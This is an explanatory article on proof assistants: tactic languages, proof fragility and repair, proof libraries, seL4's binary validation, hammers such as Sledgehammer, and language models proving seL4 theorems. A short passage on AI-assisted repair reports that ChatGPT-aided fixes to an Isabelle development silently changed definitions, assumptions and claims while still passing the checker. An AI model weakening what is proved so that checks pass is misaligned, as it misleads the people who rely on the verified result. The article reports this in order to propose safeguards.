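  | |- _ -> _        => intro
  | H : _ /\ _ |- _  => destruct H
  | |- _ /\ _        => split
  | H : ?P |- ?P     => exact H
  end.
```

Lemma swap (A B : Prop) : A /\ B -> B /\ A.
Proof. tidy. Qed.
```

Each line describes a kind of goal and what to do with it. The second line applies when some hypothesis H is a conjunction, and splits it into its parts. The last applies when a hypothesis is identical to the conclusion. `tidy` does not depend on the names of the hypotheses in a particular lemma.

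Ltac has no types, which makes larger tactics hard to debug. Its successor, Ltac2, is a typed language in the ML family, so Coq has partly returned to LCF's original approach of writing tactics in ML. Ltac also inspired Eisbach, a similar language for Isabelle.

SSReflect takes a different approach. Georges Gonthier developed it for his Coq proof of the four-colour theorem, and it gives users a compact notation for the steps of a long proof. These steps are deductions, rewriting with equations, and bookkeeping, such as naming an assumption. The proof of `swap` becomes

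```
Proof. by case=> a b; split. Qed.
```

In SSReflect, `case=> a b` splits an assumption A ∧ B into two parts and names them, `split` divides the goal, and `by` finishes the proof of what remains. "Reflect" refers to switching between a logical statement and a Boolean value that Coq can compute. A user can turn a goal about "and" and "or" into a computation for Coq to evaluate, rather than apply rules one by one.

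### Scripts and structured proofs

Readers of a tactic script have to work out the goal at each line, usually by running the script. Paulson and colleagues compare this to "playing blindfold chess". Long proofs also accumulate dozens of assumptions, which can make automatic procedures take exponentially longer.

Makarius Wenzel's language Isar, introduced in Isabelle in the late 1990s, makes the author write down the statements on the way. Here is the same small proof in Isabelle, first as a script and then in Isar:

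```
lemma "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
  apply (rule impI)
  apply (rule conjI)
   apply (erule conjunct2)
  apply (erule conjunct1)
  done
```

```
lemma "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
proof
  assume ab: "A ∧ B"
  show "B ∧ A"
  proof
    from ab show B ..
    from ab show A ..
  qed
qed
```

The script lists only rules, while the Isar text states the formulas and omits most of the rules, because the two dots make Isabelle look for a standard rule that fits. In a bigger proof, a powerful automatic method would replace the dots. Isar assumptions have names and hold only inside their block, and Isabelle can check separate blocks in parallel.

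Isar took some of its ideas from Mizar, an older system whose language resembles ordinary mathematical prose. No other proof assistant has adopted Isar as a whole, although SSReflect and Lean both borrowed its keyword `have` for stating an intermediate fact. Isar proofs take more writing than tactic scripts, and a one-line script is often enough for a lemma that nobody will read.

### From the teletype to the proof document

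Users of Edinburgh LCF worked at an ML prompt, typing expressions and reading the printed results. Paulson recalls that the system did not keep a current goal or help users manage the tree of subgoals. Later, many users kept the growing script in an editor and copied commands into a second window.

Paulson and colleagues estimate that useful interfaces took 20 years to appear. Early proposals let users point at the terms they wanted to rewrite, which Paulson and colleagues compare to dragging 10,000 files to the trash one by one. Users needed to see what they had already proved, what was left, and which theorems were available.

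Proof General, an extension of the Emacs editor, came out around 1998 and worked with both Coq and Isabelle. It divides a proof script into a checked part, which the user cannot edit, and an unchecked part. The user moves the boundary forward to run a command and back to undo one, with the current goals shown alongside. HOL never fitted this model well, because the interface has to be able to undo commands and HOL proofs are arbitrary ML code. So HOL users still work at a prompt, with some help from Emacs.

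Isabelle dropped its interactive prompt and support for Proof General in 2014. Users can now edit any part of the text in its editor, and the prover rechecks the affected parts in the background, using several processor cores.

Isar, Ltac and Proof General all appeared within a few years around 2000, when tactics were already two decades old. This timing fits the claim that seL4 and CompCert were not feasible until the tools matured, but it does not show that either project depended on these three. Isabelle's document editor replaced Proof General only after the 2009 seL4 proof. Despite better interfaces, even experts find proof assistants hard to use effectively. This difficulty motivated *QED in Context*, a study of 30 people doing their everyday work in Rocq and Lean.

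### Why proof scripts break

If someone changes the lemma to A ∧ B → A ∧ B, the Isabelle script fails at its third step, because `conjunct2` extracts B and the subgoal is A. The error appears at a line nobody changed, and the maintainer has to replay the proof to see why. The Isar proof also fails, but at the line `show "B ∧ A"`, which visibly no longer matches the lemma. The tactic `tidy` needs no change to prove the new version.

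Proof scripts also often break because of automatically generated names. If a Coq user writes `intros` without choosing names, Coq generates them, and a small edit to the statement being proved can change them all. `H0` in a later command may then refer to a different hypothesis, or to none.

Paulson wrote in *Set Theory for Verification* in the 1990s that proofs fail to replay after the slightest change to a definition or axiom. But when he strengthened a version of the pigeonhole principle, its old 28-command proof replayed perfectly. He credited Isabelle's automatic tools, which adapt to changes that would break a proof that applied a fixed list of rules.

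Later studies suggest that changes like these are a normal part of the work. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts using the verification languages F* and Verus, cites a month-long study of Coq users in which more than 75% of proof attempts required rewriting the initial definitions or specifications. Fragile scripts therefore create extra work well before a project reaches maintenance. Upkeep was the main difficulty for the team that verified Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. According to *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, proving one invariant, a property that holds in every reachable state, often meant strengthening others and updating their proofs. Upgrades of the proof assistant also break scripts, even when the project has not changed.

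The number of broken proofs can overstate the work needed to repair them, however. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested whether valid Lean proofs about short programs still worked after the programs were rewritten without changing their behaviour. Editing a single identifier repaired many of the failures caused by structural changes. The programs contained no recursion, so this result gives little indication of how hard it is to repair a proof whose invariant has become false.

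### Sturdier scripts and proof repair

Scripts are less likely to break if their authors choose names themselves or write tactics like `tidy` that don't use names. The Raft team did this, and hid the details of each component from proofs about the others so fewer proofs depended on any one definition. Paulson and colleagues report that Isar helps keep the effects of a change local, although they are judging their own system. But heavy automation can produce large proof terms that Coq checks slowly, and its failures are hard to diagnose.

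Other tools help after a change. CoqPIE, an editor for Coq, replays a proof and renames the hypotheses that have shifted. *Towards Automatic Transformations of Coq Proof Scripts* (2024) presents a tool that rewrites finished scripts, for example by combining several steps into one, to help them survive future updates. iCoq works out which proofs a change affects and rechecks only those. On the histories of several large projects, it was up to ten times faster than rechecking everything.

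Proof repair goes further and changes the proof itself. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) describes Pumpkin Pi, a Coq tool that repairs proofs after a type definition changes. Scripts are hard to transform because their meaning depends on the current goal, so Pumpkin Pi works on the proof term, which contains every step. It converts the term to the new type, then suggests a script that would produce the new term. This approach depends on Coq keeping proof terms. It covers only certain kinds of change, though *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends it to some others.

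*QED at Large* argues that proofs are a better target for automatic repair than programs. Program-repair tools often produce wrong patches because they lack a full specification, whereas a repaired proof still has to prove its theorem. This requirement guards against wrong repairs as long as the theorem and its definitions stay fixed, but language models can change both. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes extending the Rocq proof of a garbage collector, which reclaims a program's unused memory. The old proof assumed that older objects never point to younger ones, which is no longer true once programs can modify existing objects. OpenAI's Codex model helped repair the proof under a new invariant, and the final theorem stayed the same. The paper warns that the kernel would also have accepted a silently weakened theorem.

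*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a similar problem in an Isabelle project about a two-tank system. After repairs made with ChatGPT's help, Isabelle accepted everything, but a comparison with the original outline showed that definitions, assumptions and some claims had changed. The paper proposes recording in advance which statements, definitions and assumptions a repair must not change, and checking them separately from the proof.

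## Libraries of proved results

Few proofs start from the axioms. A user who needs the fact that reversing a list twice gives back the original list looks it up in a library, a collection of definitions and theorems that other people have already checked with the kernel. In the toy kernel, a library theorem would be an ordinary value of type `thm`, so `mp` could accept it as a premise.

Someone who uses a lemma from a library doesn't have to trust whoever proved it. The new proof inherits only the axioms behind the lemma, unlike a program that calls someone else's sorting routine and inherits its bugs. Readers still have to check definitions, but only those that the final statement depends on. If a proof that a program sorts lists uses a library about trees, a reader has to check the definition of "sorted". A bad definition of "balanced tree" might make the proof harder, but it couldn't make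 the result false or change its meaning.

### Growth since 1985

In 1985, LCF-style systems lacked negative numbers and decimal notation, and Paulson isn't sure that they had negative numbers even ten years later. His biggest proof in 1985 concerned a unification algorithm and contained 36 inductions. Automath users had already formalised the real numbers, but Paulson recalls that the LCF community "didn't seem to want them".

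In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it divided some floating-point numbers incorrectly. The recall cost Intel nearly half a billion dollars. After this, John Harrison, a student of Gordon's, decided to verify floating-point arithmetic for his PhD. To state how far a computed sine may be from the true one, he first needed a formal definition of the sine. In his 1996 thesis, he built the real numbers in HOL, followed by limits, derivatives, power series and integrals. He also added numerals, which HOL stored in binary and could calculate with, and a decision procedure for real algebra. Harrison developed this library because he needed it for a particular verification, so it is hard to separate the development of the tools from the projects that used them.

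In 1982 Paulson told Gordon that it would be great to formalise the prime number theorem one day. Jeremy Avigad formalised it in Isabelle in 2005. By then Isabelle users had a shared library, the Archive of Formal Proofs, which opened in 2004. It works like a scientific journal, with each contribution published as an entry. At the end of August 2026, its *Statistics* page listed 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas in 5.4 million lines.

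The entries use each other less than these totals might suggest. The most popular, a small theory about the positions of elements in a list, is used by 26 others, and the tenth most popular by 13. Many entries are finished results that nobody needs to build on, and these counts leave out the library that ships with Isabelle, which contains the most basic facts. Seven of the ten most used entries belong to computer science, including verified data structures and a tool that generates routine definitions for new data types.

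Coq's Mathematical Components library grew out of Gonthier's work on the four-colour theorem. A team he led extended it to prove the odd order theorem, a deep result about finite groups, in 2012. Its theories of groups, polynomials and matrices follow one design so that they can be used together.

Neither collection, as it stands today, can explain how the seL4 and CompCert proofs of 2009 became possible. Most of the Archive is newer than the seL4 proof, and the formal proof of the odd order theorem came three years after CompCert's. Proofs about operating systems and compilers also need few results about finite groups.

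### Words, maps, lists and processors

System proofs need facts about machine words, the fixed-size numbers that processors work with. Addition on 32-bit words wraps around, so adding 2³¹ to itself gives 0. The ordinary rule that half of x + x is x therefore fails when x is 2³¹. A word library has to restate much of school arithmetic with conditions that exclude such cases. It also has to relate arithmetic to bit operations, for example by proving that clearing the last two bits of an address rounds it down to a multiple of 4.

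Some library lemmas matter for memory safety. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) lists among seL4's invariants that every kernel object is aligned to its size and that no two objects overlap. Two aligned objects of the same size 2ⁿ can't overlap unless they have the same address, because both addresses are multiples of 2ⁿ and different multiples are at least 2ⁿ apart. Once this lemma is in the library, proofs about threads, page tables and other objects can reuse it.

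A finite map assigns values to finitely many keys, such as variable names or the addresses of objects. Proofs use one law about maps constantly. If m[k ↦ v] is the map m after an update that gives key k the value v, then

$$m[k \mapsto v](k') = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } k' = k,\\ m(k') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An assignment to one variable therefore does not change the others. Lists are just as common, because schedulers keep queues and programs keep stacks. In C a queue is a chain of pointers, and seL4's invariants require that the back links be correct and that the chain end where it should. Once a proof has shown that the pointers in memory represent a list, it can use library theorems about lists instead of reasoning about pointers.

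A processor model is the largest of these components. It defines what each machine instruction does to registers and memory. Unlike a lemma about lists, the model appears in the final theorem, so someone has to establish that it matches the real chip.

### From ARM6 to the seL4 binary

The best-documented reuse of such a model began with a project on ARM processors that was unrelated to operating systems. Starting in 2000, Anthony Fox at Cambridge formally specified version 3 of the ARM instruction set in HOL4 and proved that the design of one processor, the ARM6, implements it. Paulson names Gordon and Graham Birtwistle of Leeds as the other main participants. The model later grew to cover every instruction in versions 4 to 7. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, explains that no proof connects the newer versions to actual hardware, so Fox and Magnus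 Myreen tested the model extensively against real chips.

The seL4 team needed it because their proof stopped at the C code. They compiled the microkernel with GCC, a widely used C compiler that nobody has verified. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Myreen and Gerwin Klein checked the compiled binary against the C code. In *Translation Validation for seL4*, Sewell and Myreen (2013) say that they were "not especially interested in compilers" and wanted to validate the meaning that the seL4 proof gives to C.

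#### Decompilation into logic

Working directly with a model of a whole processor is hopelessly tedious. Myreen had written a program that extracts the relevant part automatically. Sewell and colleagues show how it treats a C function that averages two unsigned integers, which GCC turns into three instructions:

```
e0810000   add r0, r1, r0    r0 becomes r1 + r0
e1a000a0   lsr r0, r0, #1    r0 shifts right by one bit
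e12fff1e   bx  lr            return to the caller
```

For each instruction, the decompiler proves a theorem in HOL4 that says how the state after the instruction depends on the state before it. It then chains these theorems together and reads off a function,

$$\mathit{avg}(r_0, r_1) = (r_1 + r_0) \gg 1,$$

where + is addition on 32-bit words and ≫ 1 is the shift. With the function comes a theorem that if the processor starts at the first instruction with x and y in its first two registers, it will reach the return address with avg(x, y) in the first register. Loops in the machine code become recursive functions. Every step passes through HOL4's kernel, so nobody has to trust the decompiler.

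The existing decompiler needed changes before its output could match C. An ARM function receives its first four arguments in registers and the rest on the stack, a region of memory, but the seL4 team's model of C keeps local variables and parameters outside memory. For a function with eight arguments, the original decompiler therefore produced memory reads that the C version did not have. Myreen changed it to treat the stack as a list, separate from the rest of memory, so the reads became ordinary list elements. This works because seL4's C code never takes the address of a local variable.

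#### Comparison by solvers

HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL have almost the same logic, so a program can translate the decompiled functions from one to the other. Other tools then convert both the C code and the decompiled binary into a simple language of flow graphs, whose nodes assign values, branch or call functions. The remaining step is to show that each binary function refines its C counterpart.

For this the team used SMT solvers, automatic programs that decide whether a formula about, for example, words and arrays has a solution. For the averaging function, the question is whether any values satisfy

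$$i = r_0,\quad j = r_1,\quad (i + j) \div 2 \;\neq\; (r_1 + r_0) \gg 1.$$

The C and binary versions of a function agree on all inputs if the solver finds that no counterexample exists. When a function calls another, the tool assumes that the C and binary versions of the called function return equal results for equal inputs, and it proves this separately.

Loops are harder because the compiler may restructure them. If a loop in C always runs four times, GCC may replace it with four copies of its body. The tool then uses the solver to check that a fifth pass is impossible, and compares the copies. For a loop without a fixed limit, it searches for points where the two versions' executions can be matched, and proves by induction that their variables keep corresponding. The first relation it tried between the versions worked for 33 of 43 loops, but one loop took 84 attempts.

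The comparison also uses facts established by the seL4 proof. A C compiler may assume, for instance, that a program never follows a null pointer, and the compiled code can be wrong if the program does. The source-level proof had already shown that seL4 satisfies such conditions, so the solvers could assume them. Operating-system code also deliberately breaks some rules of the C standard. Klein and colleagues note that earlier methods for checking a compiler's output tend to fail on such code because they have to assume that it follows the standard.

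#### Cost and coverage

Klein and colleagues report that the work took two people roughly two person-years over 20 months. The result depends on how aggressively GCC optimises. The table gives numbers of function pairs from Sewell and colleagues for 2013 and from Klein and colleagues for 2014. seL4 is normally compiled with `-O2`.

| Outcome | `-O1`, 2013 | `-O2`, 2013 | `-O2`, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
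| Proved | 234 | 145 | 214 |
| Blocked by hardware-specific operations | 23 | 60 | 38 |
| Blocked by nested loops | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| Total | 260 | 225 | 266 |

In 2014 the proof at `-O1` covered every function in the original C verification. It left out the functions that access the hardware directly, which the C proof had also assumed correct, and the fastpath, a later, hand-optimised route for sending messages. At `-O2` it covered 80% of the pairs. Of the 52 pairs it missed, 23 were hardware functions and another 15 contained hardware-specific code that GCC had copied into them. The full guarantee therefore required `-O1`, which typically made the microkernel 15 to 25% slower, and the fastpath 38% slower.

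The team found no bugs in GCC, but they found small mismatches between the compiler and their model of C. For example, GCC stored some enumerated constants in the shortest type that fitted, while the C parser assumed 32 bits. The team changed the source code so that the sizes matched.

The C proof and the binary check start from the same output of the C parser, so an error in the parser no longer matters if both succeed. The user must instead trust the graph tools, the SMT solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, and the ARM model. This is much less to trust than a compiler, but the final result is not an LCF-style theorem. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) reports work on replaying the check with more dependable tools.

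For this extension of seL4, the claim that mature tools came first is well supported. Two person-years would hardly have been enough if the team had also had to write and test the ARM processor model it used. The 2009 proof of the C code didn't use that model.

### Why CompCert's proof did not carry over

The seL4 team first tried to remove GCC from the trusted base by using CompCert instead. CompCert could compile the microkernel after minor changes to the code, mostly removing hints meant for GCC, but the first compiled kernel crashed. The fault was in the team's instructions to the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program and which neither project had verified. The instructions relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee.

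After that repair the microkernel ran, but the two theorems still could not be combined. CompCert's theorem applies only to source programs that cannot go wrong. seL4 converts integers to pointers, for instance when it handles page tables, and the C standard leaves the effect undefined. The seL4 team deliberately allowed these conversions in its model of C, written in Isabelle. Klein and colleagues understood CompCert's model, written in Coq, to disallow them, which would make seL4 a program that can go wrong. CompCert translated the code as expected, but its theorem did not guarantee that the translation was correct.

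To close the gap, someone would have had to prove in one logic that the two models agree on seL4. The logics of Coq and Isabelle/HOL are not directly compatible. The seL4 model also mostly translates a C program into functions in Isabelle's logic without representing its C syntax. A theorem about all C programs would need such a representation, so Sewell and colleagues would have had to redo the comparison for each program. They judged this to be about as much work as comparing seL4 with its binary directly, and chose the direct comparison, though nobody showed that joining the models was impossible. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, gives the same two obstacles and adds that code from CompCert runs more slowly than code from GCC.

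### Upkeep, duplication and transfer

A library has to change with its proof assistant. In the mailing-list discussion *AFP statistics*, Nipkow (2017) estimated that every second line of an Archive entry gets modified over time, though he could not remember exactly what the figure measured. If that still holds, an Archive of the present size would have well over two million changed lines. In the same discussion, Paulson (2017) considered the figures something to be proud of, and remarked that users of certain other systems add new proofs but almost never touch old ones. Some of the changes are probably improvements rather than repairs, so keeping entries working would take fewer changes than the estimate suggests.

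The binary check for seL4 is an example of upkeep falling behind. In 2021 its developers extended it to 64-bit RISC-V processors, as microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced. That was difficult because the number of states a solver may have to consider grows exponentially with the word size. Yet in May 2026 seL4's *Verified Configurations* page listed binary correctness for only one of nine configurations, a 32-bit ARM board. The page gives no reason, but Spinale describes a tool that needs updating for changes in both seL4 and GCC. Spinale had not finished writing a new version by September 2025.

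Much of this work is also repeated across assistants. Each one needs its own integers, lists and machine words, and even famous theorems are proved again. After Avigad formalised a proof of the prime number theorem in Isabelle, Harrison formalised a different one in HOL Light.

Copying theorems between assistants is easiest when their logics nearly agree, as those of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL do. Even then, an imported theorem about HOL4's lists can't be applied to Isabelle's until someone proves that the two definitions match. The seL4 team avoided most of this problem because the functions they imported used little beyond words, memory and a stack. Copying from Coq is harder because a Coq theorem may use a type such as "list of length n", which higher-order logic doesn't have, so someone must first decide how to restate it.

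## Proof automation and Sledgehammer

Users can't apply a lemma they don't know about, and nobody knows all 325,400 lemmas in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Even a user who knows the right lemma has to apply it in the right place, often hundreds of times in a large proof. Proof automation does some of the work of finding and applying lemmas. The oldest kind, rewriting with equations, goes back to Edinburgh LCF. Sledgehammer, which passes goals to automatic provers outside Isabelle, followed about thirty years later, and language models have recently begun to write whole proofs.

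### Rewriting with equations

Isabelle's simplifier uses proved equations from left to right. It finds a part of the goal that matches the left side of an equation, replaces it with the right side, and repeats this until no equation applies. For example, list reversal is defined by the equations `rev [] = []` and `rev (x # xs) = rev xs @ [x]`, where `[]` is the empty list, `x # xs` is the list `xs` with `x` put in front, and `@` joins two lists.

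```
rev []       = []
rev (x # xs) = rev xs @ [x]
```

Suppose a user wants to prove that `rev (xs @ ys) = rev ys @ rev xs`. The proof is by induction on `xs`. In the induction step the user may assume the equation for `xs` and must prove it for `x # xs`. The simplifier rewrites the left side:

```
rev ((x # xs) @ ys)
  = rev (x # (xs @ ys))        definition of @
  = rev (xs @ ys) @ [x]        definition of rev
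  = (rev ys @ rev xs) @ [x]    induction hypothesis
  = rev ys @ (rev xs @ [x])    associativity of @
```

The right side, `rev ys @ rev (x # xs)`, simplifies to the same expression in one step. The user only has to choose the induction, so the whole proof is `by (induct xs) simp_all`.

Some equations hold only under a condition. For natural numbers, n div n = 1 requires n ≠ 0, so the simplifier calls itself to prove n ≠ 0 before replacing n div n with 1. As Paulson and colleagues note, both Edinburgh LCF and the rival Boyer–Moore prover could do this by the end of the 1970s. Isabelle added equations about quantified formulas, such as one that replaces "for all x, if x = t then P(x)" with P(t).

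### The classical reasoner

Many goals contain no useful equations. To prove A ∩ B ⊆ B ∩ A, a person would take any element a of A ∩ B, note that a belongs to both A and B, and conclude that a belongs to B ∩ A. Isabelle's classical reasoner searches for such arguments using rules like "if a ∈ A and a ∈ B then a ∈ A ∩ B". When several rules apply, it tries one and backtracks if that fails.

The rules handle ∩ the way the toy kernel handled "and", without unfolding its definition. Unfolding it would leave a longer formula in pure logic, which is harder to search. Each rule deals with one symbol, so hundreds of rules can be used together without causing a combinatorial explosion in the search. Users can add rules for their own concepts, for instance that k divides gcd(m, n) if it divides both m and n. The command `auto` combines this search with the simplifier, which Paulson and colleagues described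 in 2019 as still unique to Isabelle.

### Linear arithmetic

Proofs about programs constantly need small facts about inequalities. Suppose i, n and m are integers with i < n and n ≤ m, and the goal is i + 1 ≤ m. If the goal were false, then m ≤ i, and there would be three inequalities:

$$i + 1 \le n,\qquad n \le m,\qquad m \le i.$$

Adding the inequalities and cancelling i, n and m leaves 1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. A procedure for linear arithmetic finds such combinations automatically. "Linear" means that variables may be added together or multiplied by constants, but not multiplied by each other. Once the procedure has found which inequalities to add, it can have the kernel carry out the addition.

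Such procedures were widely available by about 1995. They don't apply directly to machine words, because x < x + 1 is false for the largest 32-bit word.

### Finding counterexamples

People often try to prove false statements. If a user types the lemma `rev (xs @ ys) = rev xs @ rev ys`, with the lists on the right in the wrong order, Isabelle immediately reports the counterexample `xs = [a1]`, `ys = [a2]`. The left side is then `[a2, a1]` and the right side is `[a1, a2]`.

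Quickcheck looks for counterexamples to a lemma by turning its statement into a program and running it on many inputs. It first used random inputs, and later versions also try all small values. Random inputs work badly for a lemma of the form "if P then Q" when almost every input makes P false, so newer versions construct inputs that satisfy P. Nitpick, the successor to a tool named Refute, instead encodes the search for a small counterexample as a problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values for the variables in a formula that make the formula true. Quickcheck runs whenever someone states a lemma, and Paulson and colleagues rank it as one of Isabelle's best-loved tools, after Sledgehammer.

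### Sledgehammer, step by step

Resolution provers are automatic programs that search for a contradiction in a set of first-order formulas. By 2002, according to Paulson and colleagues, the best of them were far stronger than Isabelle's classical reasoner, although the verification researcher Natarajan Shankar wrote that year that the approach "shows very little promise". Earlier attempts to connect such provers to proof assistants had failed because they left too much work to the user, and Sledgehammer's designers wanted a single click to be enough.

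The following lemma shows what Sledgehammer does after that click:

```
lemma "rev xs = rev ys @ zs ⟹ xs = rev zs @ ys"
```

The simplifier gets stuck on this goal because it can only use the assumption to replace `rev xs`, which doesn't occur in the conclusion. A person would see that reversing both sides of the assumption solves the problem.

Sledgehammer begins by selecting facts, since an Isabelle session offers thousands, too many for the external provers to handle. One filter, MePo, gives priority to facts that share symbols with the goal. Another, MaSh, learns from the facts that earlier proofs used. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a default setup in which the two filters together pick 2,048 facts. For this lemma, the selection should include `rev_append`, the equation proved above, and `rev_rev_ident`,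 which states that reversing a list twice returns the original list.

The next step is to translate the goal and the selected facts into first-order logic. The relevant part might look like this:

```
rev(rev(X))    = X
rev(app(X, Y)) = app(rev(Y), rev(X))
rev(a)         = app(rev(b), c)
a              ≠ app(rev(c), b)
```

The first two lines are the library facts, which hold for all X and Y. The third is the assumption, with a, b and c standing for the user's three lists. The last is the negation of the conclusion, because the provers search for a contradiction. Real translations also have to encode types, so that a prover doesn't apply a fact about lists to numbers, and replace unnamed functions such as λx. x + 1, which first-order logic lacks.

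Several provers then work on the problem in parallel. He and colleagues ran five of them, Z3, CVC5, E, SPASS and Vampire, with a limit of 60 seconds. One of them might find this chain:

$$a = \mathrm{rev}(\mathrm{rev}(a)) = \mathrm{rev}(\mathrm{app}(\mathrm{rev}(b), c)) = \mathrm{app}(\mathrm{rev}(c), \mathrm{rev}(\mathrm{rev}(b))) = \mathrm{app}(\mathrm{rev}(c), b).$$

This contradicts the last line of the translated problem.

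Isabelle doesn't trust that answer. The provers do print their reasoning, but it is hard to interpret and often ambiguous, so Sledgehammer's developers decided to take only the list of facts used, which is rarely longer than eight. Sledgehammer passes this list to a proof method inside Isabelle, usually metis, a small prover by Joe Hurd that performs every step through the kernel. A search among 2,048 facts has become a search among two, and the user gets a line to paste into the script:

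```
by (metis rev_append rev_rev_ident)
```

The metis line lists which facts to use, so later runs of the script don't need the external provers. If a bug caused Vampire to report a proof of something false, metis would fail and the user would get no theorem.

Metis can also fail, or take too long, even when the external proof is correct. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) tests whether it helps to tell metis which values the external prover chose for the variables. In the example, metis would be told to use the first fact with X = a and X = b.

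*HybridProver* (2025) notes that Sledgehammer doesn't handle induction well. Sledgehammer can prove the example only because someone has already proved `rev_append` by induction. It is most useful when users break a long argument into intermediate claims, as Isar encourages, and call it on each one.

### How often hammers succeed

The first large evaluation of Sledgehammer was "Judgement Day" (2010), in which Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow ran it on 1,240 goals from a range of Isabelle theories. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) reports that Sledgehammer found and rebuilt proofs for 48% of them, and adds that doing this by hand might have taken years. Some of the goals were probably easy. *The Elfe System* (2018) cites a rate of 34% for nontrivial goals, though it doesn't name the study.

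Sledgehammer's success rate varies widely with the test set. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) tested it on miniF2F, a collection of mathematical exercises and competition problems where the hard part is usually finding the idea. Sledgehammer alone proved 10.4% of the problems, and adding a few simple tactics raised that to 20.9%.

| Test set | Tool and limits | Proved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
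| 1,240 goals from Isabelle theories | Sledgehammer, 3 provers, 2 minutes each | 48% | *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* |
| miniF2F test problems | Sledgehammer, 5 provers, 2 minutes | 10.4% | *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* |
| Nearly 2,800 seL4 theorems | Sledgehammer, 5 provers, 1 minute | 40.3% | He and colleagues |
| Coq's standard library | CoqHammer | 44.5% | *QED at Large* |
| HOL Light benchmarks | hammer for HOL Light | 40% | *QED at Large* |

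The seL4 figure is the most relevant here, but the theorems that Sledgehammer proved had short proofs, which made up only 15% of the proof lines in the test sets. However, the experiment gave Sledgehammer whole theorems, whereas a person would also use it on the smaller goals inside a long proof.

*QED at Large* gives a further reason for caution about these experiments, which delete the proofs from a finished library and test whether the hammer can find them again. Every statement in such a library is true and the lemmas it needs are already there, but people working on an unfinished project change their definitions and discover halfway through a proof that they need another lemma.

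### CoqHammer and HOL4's hammer

HOL4 has a hammer called HOL(y)Hammer. HOL4's logic is almost the same as Isabelle/HOL's, so the translation raises similar problems. Metis was part of HOL4 before Sledgehammer existed.

CoqHammer has a harder task. First-order logic has nothing like Coq's type "list of length n", so more gets lost in translation. The external provers may also rely on "p or not p", which Coq does not assume. CoqHammer therefore uses the facts that the provers return as hints for its own proof-search tactics. A rebuilt proof that *QED at Large* prints looks much like a metis line:

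```
Proof. Reconstr.rcrush List.app_eq_unit Reconstr.Empty. Qed.
```

Here `app_eq_unit` is a lemma about two lists that join to form a list with one element.

### Which tools came in time

The seL4 proof ran from 2005 to July 2009. Leroy published the back half of CompCert's proof in 2006 and the complete compiler in 2009.

| Tool | Available | In time for seL4 | In time for CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
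| Conditional rewriting | late 1970s | yes | yes |
| Linear arithmetic | about 1995 | yes | yes |
| Classical reasoner | 1990s | yes | Isabelle only |
| Quickcheck and Refute | by 2005 | yes | Isabelle only |
| Sledgehammer | about 2007 | for the second half | Isabelle only |
| CoqHammer | paper in 2018 | Coq only | no |

Paulson recalls that Sledgehammer was under active development in 2005 but not ready until a couple of years later, and *The Elfe System* gives 2007 as the year Isabelle first offered it. The seL4 team could therefore have used an early version for about the last two years of the proof. That version was weaker than the current one, which followed a later rewrite by Jasmin Blanchette and others at Munich.

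It is an open question whether the seL4 team used Sledgehammer. *Thor* (2022) points out that the methods `metis`, `meson` and `smt` appear in Isabelle scripts almost only where Sledgehammer has put them, so someone could check by counting these calls in the 2009 version of the seL4 proof. A low count would not be conclusive, because Sledgehammer also sometimes suggests ordinary methods such as `auto`.

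CompCert is a clearer case because its proof was done without a hammer. Łukasz Czajka and Cezary Kaliszyk published their paper on CoqHammer in 2018, nine years after Leroy described the complete compiler. Even if early versions circulated before the paper, they came far too late to help. So if mature tools made both projects possible, those tools must have been mostly older ones.

### Language models on seL4

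A language model can suggest proof steps just as it suggests code, and the kernel rejects the ones that don't work. Early attempts on seL4 had low success rates. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 proved 27.06% of 340 selected theorems in a study called Selene. A later project, FVEL, gathered 29,125 theorems from the seL4 proof and trained two small models on them, but proved only 88 of the 1,077 in its test set.

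Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 seL4 proof steps, each with a written explanation of why the step makes sense. The model receives a theorem and the definitions and lemmas its proof is likely to need, then writes the entire proof without intermediate feedback from Isabelle. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems.

He and colleagues combined a small model with most of the tools described above. The model generates 128 possible next steps from the current goals, and Isabelle tries each one. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, a repair program replaces it with real lemmas that have similar names. Quickcheck and Nitpick then look for counterexamples to the new goals, and the system abandons any goals shown to be false. It continues from the most promising remaining states, and if the search runs out of attempts, it calls Sledgehammer on the best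 16.

For one theorem about signed overflow, this filtering removed most of the 8,445 steps the model proposed. Of all the proposed steps, 44.2% led to a state that the search had already reached. Quickcheck and Nitpick, which were built to spare people from attempting hopeless proofs, found counterexamples to the goals produced by 52.3% of the rest.

The full system proved 77.6% of the theorems, nearly twice as many as Sledgehammer alone. This can't be compared with the 51.67% of Zhang and colleagues, because the test sets differ. A smaller experiment on 200 theorems shows what each part contributed:

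| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, an off-the-shelf model | 5.5% |
| with search | 12.5% |
| with search and similar earlier proofs | 33.0% |
| with search, earlier proofs and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| full system, with the model trained on seL4 | 70.0% |

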